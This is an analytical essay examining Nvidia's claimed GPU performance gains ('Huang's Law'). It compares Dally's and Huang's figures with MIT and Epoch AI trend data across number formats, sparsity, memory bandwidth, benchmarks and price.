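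Dally's 32x for number formats combines two ways of counting. He explained it by energy, crediting 4x to the step from 32 bits to 16, another 4x to the step to 8, and "almost 4x" to the step to 4, which would multiply to nearly 64x. The total is 32x only if the last step counts as 2x, the usual gain in a chip's peak rate from halving the width. Going from 8 bits to Blackwell's NVFP4 format reduces data traffic by slightly less, a factor of 1.8, because NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number once its scale factors are included.

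In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" with Blackwell, since what Nvidia calls one GPU is really two dies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier Nvidia boards with several GPU dies, from the K20X's generation and the one after it. The dies on boards like the K80 communicated through a relatively slow switch, whereas Blackwell's have a purpose-built link between them, so it is more reasonable to treat Blackwell as one GPU. But the second die still needs its own silicon and power, so it makes the product faster without improving performance per square millimetre.

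Dally said that the computation needed to train a leading model had grown 10 million-fold between 2012 and about 2024, far more than the 5,000x gain. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs in parallel.

### Rubin and the 40-million figure

NVIDIA (2026) launched Blackwell's successor, Rubin, on 5 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported 50 petaflops (50,000 TFLOPS) for Rubin in NVFP4, five times Blackwell's 10. Huang's earlier figure for Blackwell, given at Computex, was 20 petaflops because it included sparsity, which the 10 leaves out.

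It is less clear whether Rubin's 50 petaflops includes sparsity. Nvidia labels it an inference rate, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the chip, assumes that it does. If so, the fair comparison is with 20 petaflops, and Rubin is only 2.5 times faster. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* also lists a training rate of 35 petaflops. The inference rate is about 1.4 times that, so it can't simply be the training rate with the usual doubling for sparsity.

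Rubin's 50,000 TFLOPS is about 12,700 times the K20X's figure on Dally's chart, but it is a floating-point rate and the chart's axis is labelled "Int 8 TOPS". Mujtaba lists Rubin's INT8 rate as 250 TOPS, slightly below the 261 of the Q8000 from 2018, because Nvidia has put nearly all of the new arithmetic into floating point.

Huang made a much larger claim at Nvidia's developer conference on 16 March 2026. In a video he narrated, included in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he said that the Vera Rubin platform provided "40 million times more compute in just ten years". The starting point was the DGX-1 of 2016, a single computer with eight P100s and 170 TFLOPS. The possible comparisons are far apart:

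- One Rubin GPU against one P100 is about 2,350x.
- One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, at 3.6 exaflops, against one DGX-1 is about 21,000x.
- Reaching 40 million times the DGX-1's rate would take about 1,900 such racks, or 136,000 GPUs.

The 40 million figure therefore seems to come from comparing one computer with a large data centre. Huang told the audience that he used to hold up a chip when he talked about Hopper, but with Vera Rubin "we think the entire system". But Mujtaba's headline puts the figure next to the memory, bandwidth and speed of a single Rubin GPU, which could lead readers to credit the chip with the whole gain.

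### Growth per year

The claims are easier to compare as yearly rates. A gain of G over n years is a growth factor of G^(1/n) per year.

| Claim | Gain | Years | Growth per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | 2x | 2 | 1.41x | Transistors on a chip |
| Huang, 2018 | 25x | 5 | 1.90x | Speed of molecular dynamics programs |
| Dally, 2020 | 317x | about 7.5 | 2.2x | Peak inference rate, FP32 to INT8 |
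| Dally, 2022 | 1,000x | 10 | 2.0x | Training performance per chip |
| Dally, 2023 | 1,000x | 10 | 2.0x | Peak inference rate, FP32 to FP8 or INT8 |
| Huang, 2024 | 1,053x | 8 | 2.4x | Peak rate, FP16 to FP4 |
| Dally, 2026 | 5,000x | 12 | 2.0x | Peak rate, FP32 to FP4, two dies at the end |
| Huang, 2026 | 40 million x | 10 | 5.8x | One computer against a multi-rack platform |

Nvidia's claims measure different things, though they look like repeated confirmations of one law because all but the last come out at roughly a doubling every year. The 2018 claim was about physics simulations. The 2022 claim, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning's New Math* (2022), was about training, and in 2023 Dally used the same thousandfold figure for inference.

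Each new version of Dally's chart also ends with a number format at least as short as the previous version's. A 4-bit format can be halved in length at most twice before it reaches a single bit, so shorter formats can't keep doubling speed every few years indefinitely. Dally still expects gains from arithmetic below FP4, according to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026).

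The growth rate also depends on the starting year. Huang's 2024 claim and Dally's 2026 claim both end with Blackwell at about 20,000 TFLOPS, but Huang's growth is 2.4x per year and Dally's is 2.0x. Dally's period includes 2012 to 2016, when performance on his chart rose only 5.4-fold, or about 1.5x per year, while Huang's starts after those years. Over a decade, 2.0x per year compounds to about 1,000x and 2.4x to about 6,000x.

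## Counting the thousandfold gain in other ways

What is counted changes the figure even more than the starting year does. Dally's 1,000x compares the peak rates of the K20X and the H100. Other reasonable counts for the same two chips range from 14x to about 500x. The first row of the table is Dally's count, and the other rows are calculations from the chips' specifications, most of which appear on his slides.

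| Measure | K20X | H100 | Gain | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate with sparsity (Dally) | 3.94 TOPS | 4,000 TOPS | 1,015x | 2.0x |
| Dense rate | 3.94 TOPS | 2,000 TOPS | 508x | 1.9x |
| Peak rate per watt | 0.017 TOPS | 5.7 TOPS | 341x | 1.8x |
| Dense rate times bit width | 126 | 16,000 | 127x | 1.6x |
| Weights read from memory per second | 62.5 billion | 3,400 billion | 54x | 1.5x |
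| Ordinary FP32 arithmetic | 3.94 TFLOPS | 67 TFLOPS | 17x | 1.3x |
| Memory bandwidth | 250 GB/s | 3,400 GB/s | 14x | 1.3x |

Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, gives 32x over ten years, so most of these counts still beat it.

The dense rate leaves out the doubling for sparsity. The gain per watt includes it but adjusts for the H100's higher power, 700 W against 235 W for the K20X. The slide that lists the 700 W figure also lists 9 TOPS per watt for the H100, which would raise the gain per watt to about 540x, but 4,000 TOPS at 700 W is only 5.7 TOPS per watt.

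### The US export-control measure

Since October 2022, US export rules have rated AI chips by a measure that largely cancels out the choice of number format. It's called Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second and without sparsity, and b is the bit width. TPP is therefore the dense rate in TOPS times the bit width. The H100's TPP is 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 in 8-bit arithmetic and 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 in FP16. The K20X's is 3.94 × 32 = 126, so the gain is 127x.

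The original rules restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and had fast connections to other chips. The A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the threshold.

TPP can understate progress in AI. If a model answers as well in 8 bits as in 32, its users get four times as many useful operations from the shorter format, but this gain does not raise the chip's TPP.

### The MIT study of 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT made the most detailed case against mixing formats. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure, so every chip affects the growth rate, not only the first and last. They found that FP16 performance grew 62% a year, or 73% with sparsity. They argue that Huang's Law overestimates growth because it compares rates in different formats, and that bit widths cannot plausibly keep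 falling.

The MIT paper compares its estimates with Huang's 2024 Computex chart, which implies growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the paper's highest estimate. Dally's chart implies only about 100%, which cuts the gap to 27 points. About half of that gap comes from the last change of number format, because Dally's growth falls to 86% if the H100 is counted at its FP16 rate with sparsity, 2,000 TFLOPS. The rest probably comes from the choice of chips and years, since the MIT data include cheaper, slower GPUs and start five years earlier.

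The MIT series also changes number format once, using FP32 rates for chips before 2016 because they could run 16-bit calculations only by emulating them in software. That seems fair, and the effect is limited. One extra doubling over 18 years adds about 4% a year, so without it growth would be about 56% a year instead of 62%.

Dropping bits is a real gain for anyone whose model still works afterwards. In the VS-Quant tests, ResNet50 lost little accuracy at 4 bits but much more at 3. ResNet50 is a small image model, so the result may not carry over to large language models. However, Nvidia has since built 4-bit arithmetic into two generations of chips. The MIT criticism is therefore more persuasive about future gains than about past ones.

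### Epoch AI's slower trend

The research group Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown only 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. That compounds to about 22x in a decade, less than Moore's Law would give.

There are two main reasons for the difference. Epoch AI includes many more kinds of hardware, such as gaming cards and chips from AMD, Huawei and others. It also puts ordinary FP16 arithmetic and FP16 on Tensor Cores in separate series. The H100 appears at about 130 TFLOPS in the first and 990 in the second, so much of the gain from matrix instructions falls between the two trends. (The separation isn't complete, as Nvidia's B200 appears in both at 2,200.)

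Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two kinds of circuit because they compete for space on the same chip. This is the better choice for AI, since a buyer who wants to multiply matrices will use the Tensor Cores. Epoch AI's trend is a better guide to general-purpose arithmetic, and Epoch AI notes on its page that Tensor Cores and special formats brought further improvements.

### How much came from Moore's Law

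Joel Hruska objected in 2020 that Huang's Law "can't exist independently of Moore's Law". He pointed out that most of the gains on Dally's 317-fold chart coincided with a new manufacturing process.

The 2023 chart partly supports Hruska. The three steps that brought a finer process (to the P100, A100 and H100) multiply to a 47x gain, and the three that didn't (to the M40, V100 and Q8000) multiply to 21x. But FP16 also doubled the P100's rate, and sparsity doubled the A100's. Without those two doublings, the steps with a finer process multiply to about 12x. Hruska also named only two steps without a finer process, leaving out the V100, which Dally lists as a 16 nm chip like the P100 before it.

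The Chip Letter replied in 2025 that Huang's Law depends on Moore's Law "only in part," and that progress without Moore's Law would have been slower but still dramatic. The V100 is good evidence for this, because much of its large gain came from matrix instructions and none from a finer process. Later chips are less clear evidence, since Nvidia needed more transistors to build larger matrix circuits.

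The essay also mistakenly puts process's contribution at 1/40 of the thousandfold gain. The factors multiply, so they don't have shares in the ordinary sense, but their logarithms add and can be compared. Measured by logarithms, number formats account for 40% of the gain, complex instructions for 37%, process for 13% and sparsity for 10%.

Even the 13% depends on where Dally drew the line between process and everything else. The H100's ordinary FP32 cores reach 67 TFLOPS in Epoch AI's hardware table, 17 times the K20X's rate. Those cores gain nothing from shorter formats, matrix instructions or sparsity. They got faster through more transistors, larger dies, higher clock speeds and more power. The Tensor Cores can do about 30 times as many 8-bit operations as the ordinary cores can do in FP32, and sparsity doubles that. So the gain can also be written as

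17 × 30 × 2 ≈ 1,000

In this split, which is as correct as Dally's, 41% of the gain comes from chips that are bigger, faster and use more power. Dividing the 17x by the threefold increase in power leaves 5.7x per watt, still more than twice Dally's 2.5x for process. Better design probably explains some of the difference. For example, the M40 was 1.7 times as fast as the K20X on the same 28 nm process.

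### Memory bandwidth and text generation

Memory holds a chip back especially often when a language model writes text.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. If it runs on a single H100 and uses all its weights for every token, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory each time, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.4 TB/s. The H100 can do the 140 billion operations for each token in 0.07 milliseconds at its dense peak rate, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A single user gets at most about 49 tokens per second, and doubling the peak arithmetic rate would hardly change that.

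Operators get around the problem by serving many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. This raises tokens per second per GPU, as Tom's Hardware explained in its report on the InferenceMAX benchmark. In the example, with about 300 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. The same calculation for the K20X, with 32-bit weights, gives about 32 requests. In practice, each request also needs memory for its own text so far, which makes very large groups harder to serve.

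The imbalance has grown for years. In the MIT data, memory bandwidth rose 23% a year while FP16 performance rose 62%. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the current shortage of memory chips to widen the gap.

Shorter formats help here too, since a chip can read four 8-bit weights in the time it needs for one 32-bit weight. From the K20X to the H100, bandwidth rose 13.6-fold, and the number of weights read per second rose 54-fold. For one user generating text, 54x is a better estimate of the hardware gain than 1,000x. Sparsity could raise it to about 87x, because pruning also reduces the data the chip must read.

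By the same reasoning, the newest features speed up inference for a single user by less than they raise peak arithmetic speed. 2:4 sparsity can speed up the reading of 8-bit weights by at most 1.6x, although the advertised peak doubles. Moving from 8-bit weights to NVFP4 can speed up reading by at most 1.8x, although the FP4 peak on Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times the FP8 peak (14,000 TFLOPS against 4,500). Arithmetic matters more when the chip reads a long prompt or serves many users, so the gains can then come closer to the peak. Mishra and colleagues measured a near-doubling in speed from sparsity on large matrix multiplications alone, not on complete models.

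Chip designers have responded to the bottleneck. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as their arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so they aren't gains per GPU, but they suggest that peak arithmetic can understate recent progress in inference as well as overstate it.

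### Measured speed-ups in MLPerf

Dally's keynote included some measured results, though for training rather than inference. They come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and compare systems with eight GPUs on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and language. In Nvidia's first H100 results, training ran up to 6.7 times as fast as in its first A100 results two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had sped up training on the A100 by up to 2.5x.

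The peak rate on Dally's chart rose only 3.2x from the A100 to the H100, while the best measured gain was 8x. A 2.5x gain from better software could account for the difference. Dally's four factors don't include software, so his chart is conservative in this respect.

Both MLPerf figures are best cases, however, and they may come from different tasks. Participants also tune their software for the test. SemiAnalysis objects in *About InferenceX* that entrants in fixed benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, so the results don't reflect performance in real use. Its competing benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), includes long coding sessions by AI agents.

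Peak rates have a related weakness. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates them at the chip's boost clock, which the chip can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its power rating and overheats.

### Performance per dollar

The H100 also costs much more than the K20X did, and none of the counts so far allow for price. In the MIT data, launch prices rose 15% a year across all datacentre GPUs and 23% a year for each year's fastest model. FP16 performance per dollar still grew 41% a year, almost exactly the rate of Moore's Law. That estimate is less certain than the others because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips.

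Epoch AI reached a similar result using the export-control measure. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, a gain of about 49% a year.

Epoch AI also finds that value for money, averaged across spending on AI chips, has grown 49% a year since 2023, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives that figure. Value for money rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. A trend based on a few chip generations can therefore look very different depending on its end date.

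The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of arithmetic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 13. Both figures include better models as well as better chips. The Chip Letter cites OpenAI's estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months over seven years, a reduction of about 38x.

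### Room for further gains

Hruska doubted in 2020 that the gains could continue, because chipmakers had been picking "low-hanging fruit" such as shorter number formats. The Chip Letter agreed with him on this point and proposed a "weak form" of Huang's Law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's Law but at a rate that declines over time. This is more plausible than a permanent yearly doubling, but it predicts much less. It doesn't give a rate, so it is compatible with almost any slowdown until growth falls to 41% a year, the pace of Moore's Law.

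Some of Dally's factors can still improve more than others. Number formats can be halved at most twice more. Complex instructions can add almost nothing, because overhead is down to about 11% by Dally's 2026 figure, and removing all of it would save only that much energy. Sparsity could bring another doubling if models still worked with one nonzero weight in four. Finer processes will probably bring further gains, but process was already one of the smaller factors on Dally's list.

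Nvidia has also made gains in a way that isn't on the list, by taking chip space from other kinds of arithmetic. Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, which the H100 could process at up to 67 TFLOPS. The B300 of 2025 reaches less than 2 TFLOPS. This frees transistors for AI, but Nvidia can't repeat it because nearly all of the 64-bit speed is already gone.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at past rates, because much of the past growth came from short-term measures such as lower precision and multiple dies. They also show that the gains weren't unique to Nvidia. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16, thanks to Tensor Cores. AMD added its own matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's.
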